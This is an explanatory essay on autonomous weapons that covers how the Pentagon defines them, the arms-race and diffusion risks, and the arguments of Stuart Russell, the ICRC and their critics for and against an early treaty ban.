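# Military AI arms races, the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups, and the case for an early ban

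## The question and its terms

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Navies have used limited versions for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Cheap drones and image-recognition software now make much broader uses possible, and many AI researchers, campaign groups and governments want to prohibit some or all of these weapons before they become common. Thousands of researchers signed an open letter calling for such a ban in 2015, and the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed the subject for 13 years.

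The question is whether states should give up a class of weapon because of harms that have mostly not yet happened. They would lose military capabilities immediately. For example, an army whose enemy jams its radio links could no longer use drones that find their targets without a link. In return, a ban would prevent or delay an arms race between rival powers and the spread of the weapons to terrorists and warlords. Nobody can observe a disaster that a treaty prevented, which is one reason the dispute has gone on so long.

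### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual starting point is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials cite as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...", where "engage" means attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) found this definition almost unchanged from the first edition, published in 2012, except that the word "human" no longer appears before "operator". On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use.

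Governments have no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The American categories depend mainly on what the operator does and much less on how sophisticated the machine is. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes the steps of an attack, which soldiers call the kill chain: finding and tracking possible targets, identifying them, alerting an operator, ranking the targets, timing the shot and steering the weapon to the target. The Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous even if software does all of these jobs, provided that an operator has decided what to attack.

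The operator may choose an individual object or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but choosing a model of tank is not enough. *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018) says more generally that soldiers for centuries aimed at a particular object, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon supplies a description in advance and the machine attacks whatever fits it.

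| Weapon | How the target is chosen | Place on the Pentagon's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | A distant pilot picks the target and decides when to fire | Not autonomous in its targeting |
| Drone with terminal guidance | A pilot picks the target; software steers the last stretch | Semi-autonomous |
| Loitering munition that searches for a class of target | A person sets the type of target; software picks the individual one | Autonomous |
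| Ship's automatic missile defence | Software picks out incoming missiles and fires; the crew can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised |

A loitering munition is an explosive drone that stays in the air over an area until it has something to strike. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, had terminal guidance. According to Just Security's July 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, human operators did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive, when the drone could keep pursuing the chosen target even if the data link failed. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radar transmitters. It arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon long before the present wave of AI.

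Real operations do not always fit the table. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether drones that then search the area for single tanks are still attacking the group the commander chose.

The same machine can also move between categories. The American company Anduril makes drones called Altius, which can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Removing that step would turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, and an inspector would see no change to the airframe.

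There is also a dispute over whether the individual weapon is the right thing to define. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. The practical worry is that if software in a command centre picks the targets and an ordinary missile flies to the coordinates, a rule about missiles will not cover the targeting software.

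### Why "offensive" is hard to define

The signatories of the 2015 letter asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons only. Missiles can reach a ship faster than its crew can deliberate, and few people want to take away the automatic missile defence that is its last protection. But Ganascia and colleagues point out that the letter's drafters shortened the Pentagon's definition, leaving out the sentence that covers weapons a human supervises and can override. If that sentence is restored, a ship's missile defence is plainly an autonomous weapon, and only the word "offensive" would keep it legal under the ban.

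"Offensive" is a poor term for classifying weapons, because a weapon that defends can also make an attack possible. Automatic missile defence, for example, allows a destroyer to sit off a hostile coast and bombard it. A munition that homes in on radars can open the way for an invader's bombers, but a defender can also use it to disable the invader's radars.

The Pentagon regulates autonomous weapons without a general definition of "offensive". Under its 2023 directive, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the rule for an urgent military need. A supervised weapon is exempt from this review if it targets objects rather than people and defends a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against a very fast or very large attack. The 2023 revision extended the exemption to weapons that defend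 uncrewed vehicles and vessels. According to the trade news site Breaking Defense, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought this change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, as long as its self-defence system targets equipment and not people. Such a robot could walk deep into enemy territory and still be defending itself when it shot down drones sent to stop it.

### Racing and diffusion

Advocates of a ban warn of an arms race between states and of diffusion. Diffusion means the spread of the weapons, their parts or the skill to use them, especially to armed groups such as insurgents, terrorists and drug cartels. People often treat the two as one problem, and each can make the other worse. Large state orders lower prices, and some of what states buy is lost, stolen or resold.

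Still, an arms race and the spread of weapons to armed groups could each happen without the other. The United States and the Soviet Union raced in nuclear weapons for decades and no armed group obtained one, in large part because the material for a bomb is hard to make. Two great powers might likewise race to build large robotic submarines that no cartel could buy, launch or maintain. Conversely, even if no states were competing, an insurgent group could fit a hobby drone with image-recognition software from the civilian market. Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a general-purpose technology with most of its investment in the private sector. A treaty between Washington and Beijing might therefore end a race without taking such drones or software off the market.

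The security dilemma is the usual explanation of why states compete even when none of them wants a war. In a 1978 passage that Scharre quotes, Robert Jervis wrote that many of "the means by which a state tries to increase its security" make other states less secure. Suppose that one state, afraid of a surprise attack, lets its weapons fire without human approval. Its neighbour now has less time to react and cannot be sure that the change is only for defence, so it automates its own weapons, and neither state is safer even though both acted sensibly. Charles Glaser adds that making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, since it may deter an attack; the trouble comes from the rival's response. Scharre's historical example is poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly out of fear of French work on gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered more without either side gaining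 a significant advantage.

The term "arms race" is often used loosely in headlines and speeches for any contest between states to adopt a technology for military use. In the strict sense, an arms race is abnormally fast military growth in two or more states, caused by their rivalry with each other. The political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a numerical test for arms races in this sense in 1979.

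### The forms restraint can take

A full ban would forbid states from making, holding or using any weapon that selects its own targets, including missile defences on ships unless the treaty exempted them. A narrower ban would cover only weapons that target people. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) made a limited version of this distinction when it allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that combines prohibitions with regulations.

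A rule requiring human control leaves autonomous weapons legal but specifies what role a person must play in their use. Governments disagree about the wording. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, while NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained in 2016 that they had left the phrase vague on purpose because the right level varies with the setting. That flexibility is useful to commanders, but it also makes a breach hard to prove.

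Some members of Congress want to put such a rule into law. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would set requirements for human judgment when the Defense Department uses autonomous weapons. A Senate panel has also approved rules on autonomous weapons as part of the annual defence bill. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (July 2026) describes the Senate rules' path through the full Congress as uncertain.

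A moratorium stops development or use for a set time or until a condition is met, such as finding a reliable way to test the weapons. It suits people who think the danger is serious but unproven, because states can let it lapse if the fears prove wrong. But a rival that ignores the pause can use it to catch up.

Export controls restrict who else can buy a state's weapons, parts or software, but they don't limit the state's own arsenal. The Pentagon already requires security and disclosure reviews for foreign sales of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. These controls mainly affect diffusion. They do little to restrain two rivals that each build their own weapons, and they work poorly on parts that any hobbyist can order.

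A single state or company can also limit itself. Directive 3000.09 is a mild example. On Just Security's reading, the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but the department has not directly stated that it does not deploy them, and the directive sets up a route to approval rather than a prohibition. The government can also rewrite its own policy, as the June memorandum showed.

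Companies have even less freedom to act. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, partly over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. In June the White House ordered agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with firms that repeatedly act against its policy. Under that policy, no company should be able to block or disable an AI system on which American forces depend. A firm can refuse to supply a weapon, but it may lose its other government business, and its refusal does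 not bind its competitors.

### The argument in seven premises

An early ban is one that states adopt before a weapon is widespread or its predicted harm has occurred. The argument for one rests on two dangers, an arms race between states and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups. Someone who accepts only one of these dangers can still support a ban, but has less harm to weigh against its drawbacks. The argument fails, however, unless the weapons work, a ban would do some good with acceptable drawbacks, and states should not wait for more certainty.

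1. Autonomous weapons are feasible: they work well enough, or soon will, for armed forces to want them.
2. If one major power develops them, its rivals will race to do the same.
3. Such racing is dangerous, because it makes war more likely or harder to control.
4. The weapons will spread beyond the states that first build them.
5. Armed groups could do grave harm with them, beyond what they can already do by other means.
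6. A ban would reduce these dangers at an acceptable cost.
7. The uncertainty that remains is no reason to wait.

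## The case for a ban before the weapons spread

The best-known argument for an early ban is an open letter that AI researchers released on 28 July 2015, at the opening of a large AI conference. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, helped launch it. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, hosts the text and verifies the signatures. In an early count, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2015) reported signatures from 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other people. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Russell (2022) later counted 4,667 AI researchers, among them "almost the entire leadership of the field".

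AI researchers know a great deal about whether someone can build autonomous weapons. But much of the letter concerns how states compete and how arms markets work, and these researchers have no special authority on those subjects.

### From one power's decision to the black market

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) estimated that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". Its example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. The letter mentioned the dispute over whether robots would spare soldiers' lives or make wars easier to start, but it considered the key question to be whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one.

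The signatories argued that if any major military power pushed ahead, a race would be "virtually inevitable". The weapons need no costly or rare materials, so every significant military power would be able to mass-produce them cheaply. They would eventually reach the black market, and then terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories thought the weapons ideal for assassinations, for subduing populations and for killing members of a particular ethnic group. They therefore wanted states to ban offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control" before the race began.

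Under this argument, armed groups do not need to invent autonomous weapons, because state orders make them plentiful enough for the groups to get. A treaty between governments could therefore protect people against groups that would never obey one. Russell defended this point before the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He conceded that targeting software will spread whatever governments do and that trying to contain it is probably futile, but the ban would apply to the physical weapons. Islamic State converted civilian drones in small numbers, but Russell did not think it could have set up a factory to make millions.

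He added that a group with only a few drones gains nothing from autonomy, because human pilots are more effective. This argument is less convincing where the defender can jam radio links, because even a small group then has a reason to want drones that need no pilot.

The letter's most quoted phrase is that autonomous weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The Kalashnikov was a Soviet army rifle before it became the standard weapon of insurgents. Russell told the committee that about 100 million AK-47s are now outside government hands. He expected autonomous weapons to spread on a similar scale, at a price that might fall to about £6, the price of a landmine.

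The signatories contrasted autonomous weapons with nuclear weapons, which need scarce materials that governments can guard. The motors, cameras and chips in a small armed drone are ordinary commercial goods, and explosives are far easier to obtain than plutonium. Russell said in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* in 2019 that the technology for a working prototype already existed and that the remaining barrier was mass production, which is why he wants a treaty to prevent it.

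People who might have profited from the weapons also supported a ban. Conn (2017) reported in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* that founders and chief executives of nearly 100 companies in 26 countries had signed a second letter, addressed to the United Nations.

### Why removing the operator matters

The Kalashnikov comparison covers price and availability, but it understates Russell's greatest fear, which is scalability. Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, called a weapon scalable if its owner can increase its impact "just by having lots more of it". Rifles are not scalable in this sense, because a million of them can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and feeding, training and supplying an army of that size takes practically a whole state. A few people are enough to acquire and program a million autonomous weapons.

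Remotely piloted drones, like rifles, each need a person to operate them, so a group with 20 trained pilots can fly about 20 drones at a time. If the drones choose their own targets, the same 20 people can launch as many as they can afford.

Russell has given rough figures for this, while calling the scenario speculative. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive, and an ordinary shipping container could hold a million of them. If each cost as little as a landmine, a million would cost about £6 million, less than the roughly $9 million Russell gave as the price of one new American tank. No one sells such a weapon for anything close to the price of a landmine, and the total excludes the cost of delivering the container to its target.

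Russell calls a swarm of autonomous weapons a weapon of mass destruction, and in some ways a more usable one than a nuclear bomb. The attacker could program it to kill only the men of a city, or only one ethnic group, without destroying buildings or leaving a radioactive crater. Nuclear war also has an obvious threshold, which leaders have been afraid to cross since 1945. Russell argues that a conflict fought with swarms could grow gradually from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand, without any single step looking like the start of a catastrophe.

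None of this depends on machines with self-awareness or intentions of their own. Russell compares their autonomy to that of a chess program, which picks the moves after a person presses "start". Officials have often missed this. In an interview with Crowder (2017), Russell recalled a senior Defense Department official assuring him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the malevolent computer in the *Terminator* films. Russell and his colleagues made the short film *Slaughterbots* partly to correct that misunderstanding.

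The weapons don't have to be very reliable. A self-driving car must almost never make a mistake, but Russell thinks a weapon that works 80% of the time is adequate by military standards. An attacker who wants better odds can send three. If each has an 80% chance of success and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But the failures might not be independent, since one good countermeasure could stop all three.

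The argument also explains why Russell is not persuaded by the claim that precise machines would spare civilians. That claim assumes that armies will use autonomous weapons on the same occasions, and against the same people, as they now use soldiers and piloted drones. Russell compares this to assuming that cruise missiles would be used only where spears had been. Better recognition software would also help someone pick out victims by age or ethnicity. Russell now considers the campaigners' early focus on accidental killings of civilians, such as children with toy guns, a strategic mistake.

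### An appeal to self-interest

Russell did not expect moral arguments to sway the governments that matter, so he argued that autonomous weapons would make them less safe. Great powers are strong partly because large-scale violence is expensive. If it becomes cheap, they lose more than anyone else. American biologists made a similar case against germ weapons to President Johnson in 1966, and President Nixon renounced those weapons three years later.

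Russell calls the opposite assumption the "sole ownership fallacy". Officials often say that autonomous weapons protect their own soldiers, but this is true only while the enemy has none. He pointed to Ukraine, where piloted drones on both sides had made trenches much less safe.

When Russell presented this case to CCW delegates in Geneva in 2015, the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela were delighted, but the Americans and British were not. This was discouraging, because he had argued that the great powers had the most to gain from a ban. He suspected that the American and British governments cared more about staying ahead of any enemy who might develop AI weapons. They may also have doubted that the weapons would spread as he predicted.

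### Why advocates want to act early

A government that signs a ban before a weapon enters service gives up only a plan. Ten years later, it might have to destroy stocks, close production lines and retrain units whose tactics depend on the weapon, possibly in the middle of a war. Companies and officers who depend on the weapon for income or careers will lobby to keep it. In *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, published in Scientific American, the roboticist Noel Sharkey wrote that contractors seeking profits and commanders afraid of falling behind were already driving development in 2020. He expected the weapons' use to expand step by step once military powers had them in their arsenals.

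*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an advocacy paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, makes the same argument. The Red Cross notes that states banned blinding lasers before those weapons were in wide use. It adds that clear rules now would save manufacturers from costly redesigns later.

If the Kalashnikov comparison is right, a ban is also urgent because a treaty that stops new production cannot recover weapons that dealers have already sold. Russell also worried in 2016 that the public would object too late. He expected strong objections once people saw footage of robots killing unarmed civilians, but by then the weapons would exist in large numbers.

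Advocates have not been good at predicting how long states had to act. Russell's robotics colleagues told him around 2015 that the weapons were at most 18 months away, and in January 2016 he called the next 12 to 18 months of diplomacy crucial. In 2023 he told the House of Lords committee that the weapons had arrived more slowly than most people in AI expected, partly because Western armed forces were afraid of breaking the laws of war. The critics' forecasts were no better. A Russian ambassador told Russell in 2017 that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

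### The reply to the charge that a ban is unrealistic

Critics say that a country that gives up autonomous weapons will be at the mercy of rivals that keep them. Advocates reply that they are proposing that countries give up the weapons together, by treaty.

Russell criticised the British government's position in his evidence to the Lords. Britain had said that it would not use weapons without meaningful human involvement, yet it opposed a treaty that would hold other countries to the same promise. If the weapons could decide a war, he said, this was a policy of "military suicide", because Britain was insisting that its enemies stay free to use what it had renounced. The only explanation he could find was that Britain defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that it had renounced only weapons that may never exist.

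Advocates have also tried to reduce what the great powers would give up under a ban. Russell does not object to antimissile systems, or to using AI to detect surprise attacks. In late 2019 he and other supporters of a ban met some of its opponents at Tegmark's house. They discussed outlawing only weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload, which would prohibit swarms of small anti-personnel drones but let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell thinks this would be better than nothing. But states would in effect have accepted that machines may decide whom to kill, and manufacturers would keep pressing for cheaper and more agile weapons.

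The reply works only if the main rivals join the treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) urges willing states to go ahead even if others refuse. A country that joined such a treaty could face an enemy armed with weapons it had given up, as the critics warned.

### What advocates ask for in 2026

Most leading advocates no longer argue mainly about "offensive" weapons. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and to restrict the rest by limiting the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross confirmed at a briefing in August that the aim was to prohibit only the most dangerous types (United Nations, *UN Geneva press briefing chaired by Alessandra Vellucci, Director, UN Information Service*, 2026).

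The Red Cross proposal avoids the trouble with the word "offensive", since a ship's missile defence would clearly stay legal. But it would leave more of an arms race untouched. A robotic submarine that hunts warships would probably have fallen under the ban the signatories wanted in 2015. The Red Cross proposal would only restrict it, provided its behaviour was predictable.

Stop Killer Robots likewise wants a prohibition on anti-personnel systems, and rules to keep meaningful human control over the others. In August it counted 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and asked the CCW to allow one year to negotiate it. The Future of Life Institute still wants to outlaw all fully autonomous weapons. Its *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026) repeated that demand in February, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

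UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in July that international law must ban "killer robots" and that states should not wait for an atrocity (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). In August, he and Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly called for a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

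The five statements rest on different grounds:

| Statement in 2026 | Racing between states | Spread to armed groups | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February | Unintended escalation, with no direct mention of a race | Yes, as a threat to American security | Dignity, liberty, unreliable AI |
| ICRC, June | Yes, an arms race is speeding up deployment | Yes, including criminal organisations | Harm to civilians, law, ethics |
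| Guterres, July | No | No | The decision to take a life must stay human |
| Stop Killer Robots, August | No | No | Human control, law, harm to civilians |
| Guterres and Spoljaric, August | Yes, a race is "well underway" | Only a general warning about proliferation | A "moral red line", law, accountability |

The Future of Life Institute, which hosted the original 2015 letter, still makes the letter's argument most fully. The Red Cross mainly objects that users lose control over whom they strike, and it treats arms races and the spread of the weapons as reasons to act quickly. The legal concern is that a machine cannot make the judgements that the laws of war require of people. It may also be hard to establish who was responsible if a weapon picks the wrong target.

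The wording has also changed because the weapons now exist. In 2015 the signatories wanted to stop a race from starting, while Guterres and Spoljaric describe one already under way. Advocates can still describe a ban on weapons that target people as early. Gisel said in August that there was no confirmed evidence that fully autonomous weapons had been used against people, although events were moving in that direction.

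Advocates of a ban have not yet secured treaty negotiations. In May 2025, Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*. Halfway through the CCW's review conference in November, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition.

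### Which premises carry the weight

Russell's version of the case depends most on premise 5, that armed groups could do grave harm beyond what they can already do. If that is wrong, autonomous drones are no more of a threat than other small arms. His argument also requires a strong form of premise 4, in which the weapons reach armed groups by the thousand, because a handful of converted hobby drones will not produce the effect of scale. Premise 6 depends on whether a treaty can prevent mass production even though the software is freely available.

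The race in premise 2 matters less than the letter's wording suggests, because a single country that mass-produced the weapons and sold them widely could supply the black market even without a rival. On premise 3, the signatories objected mostly to what the race would produce and barely argued that racing itself makes war more likely. Sharkey did argue this, imagining that a faulty sensor on a Russian autonomous tank sets off a battle with NATO's machines and that 22 minutes later tanks are closing on several capitals.

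The argument from dignity depends on almost none of these premises. Someone who believes that a machine must never decide to kill a person will object to even a single weapon that never misses and is owned only by a careful army. Evidence about arms races and black markets cannot refute that view. But the argument gives a government that does not share the view little reason to give up a useful weapon, which is why Russell appealed to governments' self-interest.

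## The case against an early ban

People oppose an early ban for different reasons. Some researchers doubt that autonomous weapons will arrive soon or do unusual harm. Some philosophers and roboticists expect some of these weapons to be useful and want governments to license them. The American and Russian governments do not want new rules to hold back their military AI. These views are hard to combine, since a government cannot easily argue that the weapons are far off and also that it must have them before its rivals do.

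### The threat is unproven

The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia of Sorbonne University, Catherine Tessier of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and the philosopher Thomas Powers wrote a point-by-point reply to the 2015 letter. The three shared the signatories' unease about the weapons but thought scientists should not lend their authority to claims the science does not support. They rejected premise 1, that the weapons work or soon will, and premise 5, that armed groups could do grave new harm with them. They also rejected premise 7, because they did not think a small chance of catastrophe was a good enough reason to act.

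Ganascia and colleagues object partly to the word "autonomous", which people use for a machine that reacts to a preset signal, a missile that adjusts its path towards a target it has recognised, and a machine that searches an area for a type of target. The letter also switched between "autonomous weapons" and "AI weapons", although an autopilot may contain no AI and a weapon with AI route-planning may leave the targeting to a person. They would rather ask which jobs software does and how far a person shares control of them during a mission. This criticism of the letter is fair, but it applies less to the Red Cross's current proposal, which sets specific limits on how armies use the weapons.

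The technical argument against an early ban is more important. In 2018, weapons could already identify large objects such as radars, tanks and missile batteries by comparing sensor signals with a library of known signatures. The software could not judge what was happening around the object, such as whether civilians were nearby. To handle complicated targets in complicated places, a weapon would need a mathematical description of every situation it might meet, and battlefields have no standard situations. It would also have to work out whether an attack respected the laws of war, which require soldiers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to use force in proportion to its purpose. Nobody knows how to turn those principles into precise criteria.

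Ganascia and colleagues give the example of child soldiers. If people cannot tell from photographs which children are soldiers and which are playing at war, a machine that learns from the same photographs will not be able to either. They conclude that such problems would delay the weapons the signatories feared, "perhaps indefinitely".

That forecast, which the war in Ukraine has since tested, is mostly about weapons that could make the legal judgements of a good soldier. A warlord who wants to kill everyone in a village does not need such a weapon. Neither does an army that sends drones after tanks in an area civilians have left, because Ganascia and colleagues said software could recognise a tank. They could therefore be right about robot infantry in a crowded city and still be wrong about premise 1.

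They were less sceptical about arms races. They denied that autonomous weapons were bound to replace soldiers, and they saw no states racing to deploy offensive ones in 2018. (Scharre also denies that there is an AI arms race.) But they thought a race probable if a major power pushed ahead, and possible that the weapons would become as common as Kalashnikovs. They found it implausible that both would happen, because if only major powers could afford to develop the weapons, poor countries and armed groups could not afford to buy them. Nuclear weapons, for example, started a race but spread to only a few states.

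This argument is weak. A weapon that is expensive to invent can still be cheap to copy, and the signatories never said that only major powers could make autonomous weapons. Ganascia and colleagues partly concede this, accepting that military powers might develop the weapons first and that others might then copy some of them. They also note that if the technology became cheap, major powers would have a strong incentive to stay "a step ahead". In that case, the spread of the weapons would itself encourage an arms race.

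They were also not convinced that the weapons are especially harmful. They saw no evidence that an autonomous weapon would pick out an individual, or members of an ethnic group, better than a piloted drone does, and they doubted that people who fight dirty wars care much about precision. Autonomy puts more distance between soldiers and their targets but does not make an explosive more powerful, so they thought the bow and the musket were better comparisons than the atomic bomb.

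Russell's answer is about scale. The number of weapons one person can use does not depend on how powerful or precise each one is. Ganascia and colleagues discuss firepower, precision and diffusion, but not scale. The letter had not spelled out this argument, but Russell had in 2016, two years before their reply.

The signatories also compared AI researchers to the chemists and biologists who supported bans on chemical and biological weapons. Ganascia and colleagues reply that German and French chemists developed mustard gas and phosgene during the First World War, and that many great physicists worked on nuclear weapons. They attribute the bans to public horror after the war, not to scientists. They leave out the American biologists who lobbied President Johnson against germ weapons. But their account points to a difficulty for an early ban, because the public has had no comparable experience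 of autonomous weapons. The ban on blinding lasers shows that states can sometimes act without such experience.

Ganascia and colleagues also thought a ban unnecessary because they misread the Pentagon's 2012 directive as a ten-year moratorium. The directive set up a procedure for approving the weapons. On precaution, they quote Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote in their 2009 book *Moral Machines* that few people would give up 50 years of progress in computing because of fears in the 1950s of a robot takeover. Supporters of new rules reply that waiting for proof may leave it too late to act. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chairs the CCW's expert talks, gave that warning in March (Al-Monitor, 2026).

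### Regulate, do not ban

Thomas Simpson, an Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marine, and the philosopher Vincent Müller expect autonomous weapons to arrive one day and think armies may sometimes be entitled to use them. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (2015), they reject premise 6. They think a ban has a serious drawback because it would also rule out weapons that make war less dangerous for civilians.

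They were answering the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had asked in 2007 whom to put on trial if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed surrendering soldiers. Sparrow argued that the designers could not have predicted what a machine that learns would do, the commander had not ordered the crime, and the machine could not suffer punishment. He concluded that nobody would be responsible, so armies must not use such weapons.

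Simpson and Müller reply with the example of child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle may not be fully responsible for a killing, but Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is clearly responsible for what those children did. Likewise, people who deploy a machine that is not competent to fight are to blame for the result.

They then borrow the engineering idea of a "tolerance level", which is how reliable a system has to be. If a bridge with a five-ton limit collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. But if the bridge was built to a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, perhaps nobody is. For autonomous weapons, governments would decide how reliably a machine must attack only combatants, engineers would have to meet that standard,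 and commanders would have to use the machine only in approved conditions. Even if they all did so, some civilians might still die without anyone being to blame.

It is not obvious why enemy civilians should accept the use of robots, since they bear the risk while the other side's soldiers stay at home. Simpson and Müller answer that robots are permissible only if they expose these civilians to a lower risk of unjust death than an all-human army would, and only if that risk is as low as the technology allows. An army therefore may not protect its own soldiers by putting enemy civilians in more danger.

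To test whether the arrangement is fair, they adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman about a population of 20 million:

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
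| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it is objectionable because a million people face five times their original risk for the benefit of everyone else. Under G, everyone is safer than before, though some people gain more than others. H would be fairer than G, but robots cannot achieve it, because they remove all the risk to one side's soldiers but only some of the risk to the other side's civilians. Simpson and Müller therefore compare robots that meet their conditions to G, and think the civilians could reasonably accept their use.

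They expected some weapons to pass this test, most obviously in air combat, underwater, in space and in nearly uninhabited places. They also suggested robots that would patrol the border of eastern Ukraine and attack Russian armour and artillery crossing it, since those vehicles have distinctive shapes and heat signatures.

The argument compares the same war with and without robots. Suppose robots halve the risk to civilians in each war, but governments, no longer afraid of losing soldiers, go to war three times as often. Civilians would then face one and a half times the original risk. Simpson and Müller call this kind of objection serious and do not claim to have answered it. They also worry that governments with robot armies could fight without the consent of their people. They therefore have a good reply to the view that killing by robot is always wrong, but have not refuted the warnings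 about arms races and diffusion in premises 2 to 5.

Opponents of an early ban concede that the 1997 agreement between states to ban anti-personnel landmines undermines the claim that rivals will always build a weapon anyway. They also concede that it is easier to give up a future benefit than one people already rely on.

### Whether machines could fight more lawfully

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. He calls being human "the weakest point in the kill chain" and points to the many atrocities soldiers commit. They kill civilians out of revenge or fear, because of bad training or unclear orders, and sometimes because they enjoy it.

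A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. It feels no anger or panic. It may also avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress see only the evidence that fits what they already believe. Arkin's example is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also expects robots to have better sensors and to combine information faster than people can. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, and the soldiers might behave better because they knew it was watching.

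Arkin thinks the goal is achievable "but not soon and not easily". His laboratory had tested only a prototype in simulation, partly with US Army funding. Arkin (2015) wanted robots used only for narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding the Korean demilitarised zone. They would work alongside soldiers in wars between states, not against insurgents, and people would be able to override them.

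He also supported a moratorium on developing and deploying the weapons until researchers could show whether they would save civilians, and he said he was not averse to a ban if they could not. Governments that want to move quickly therefore have less support from him than they might think. He objects to premise 6 because a permanent ban could cost civilian lives, but by supporting a moratorium he accepts that uncertainty can be a reason to wait before using a weapon.

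*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the Blog of the APA, argues that states would be obliged to use autonomous weapons even if they only matched piloted drones in complying with the laws of war, because fewer people would then suffer the psychological harm of killing or carry the guilt for it.

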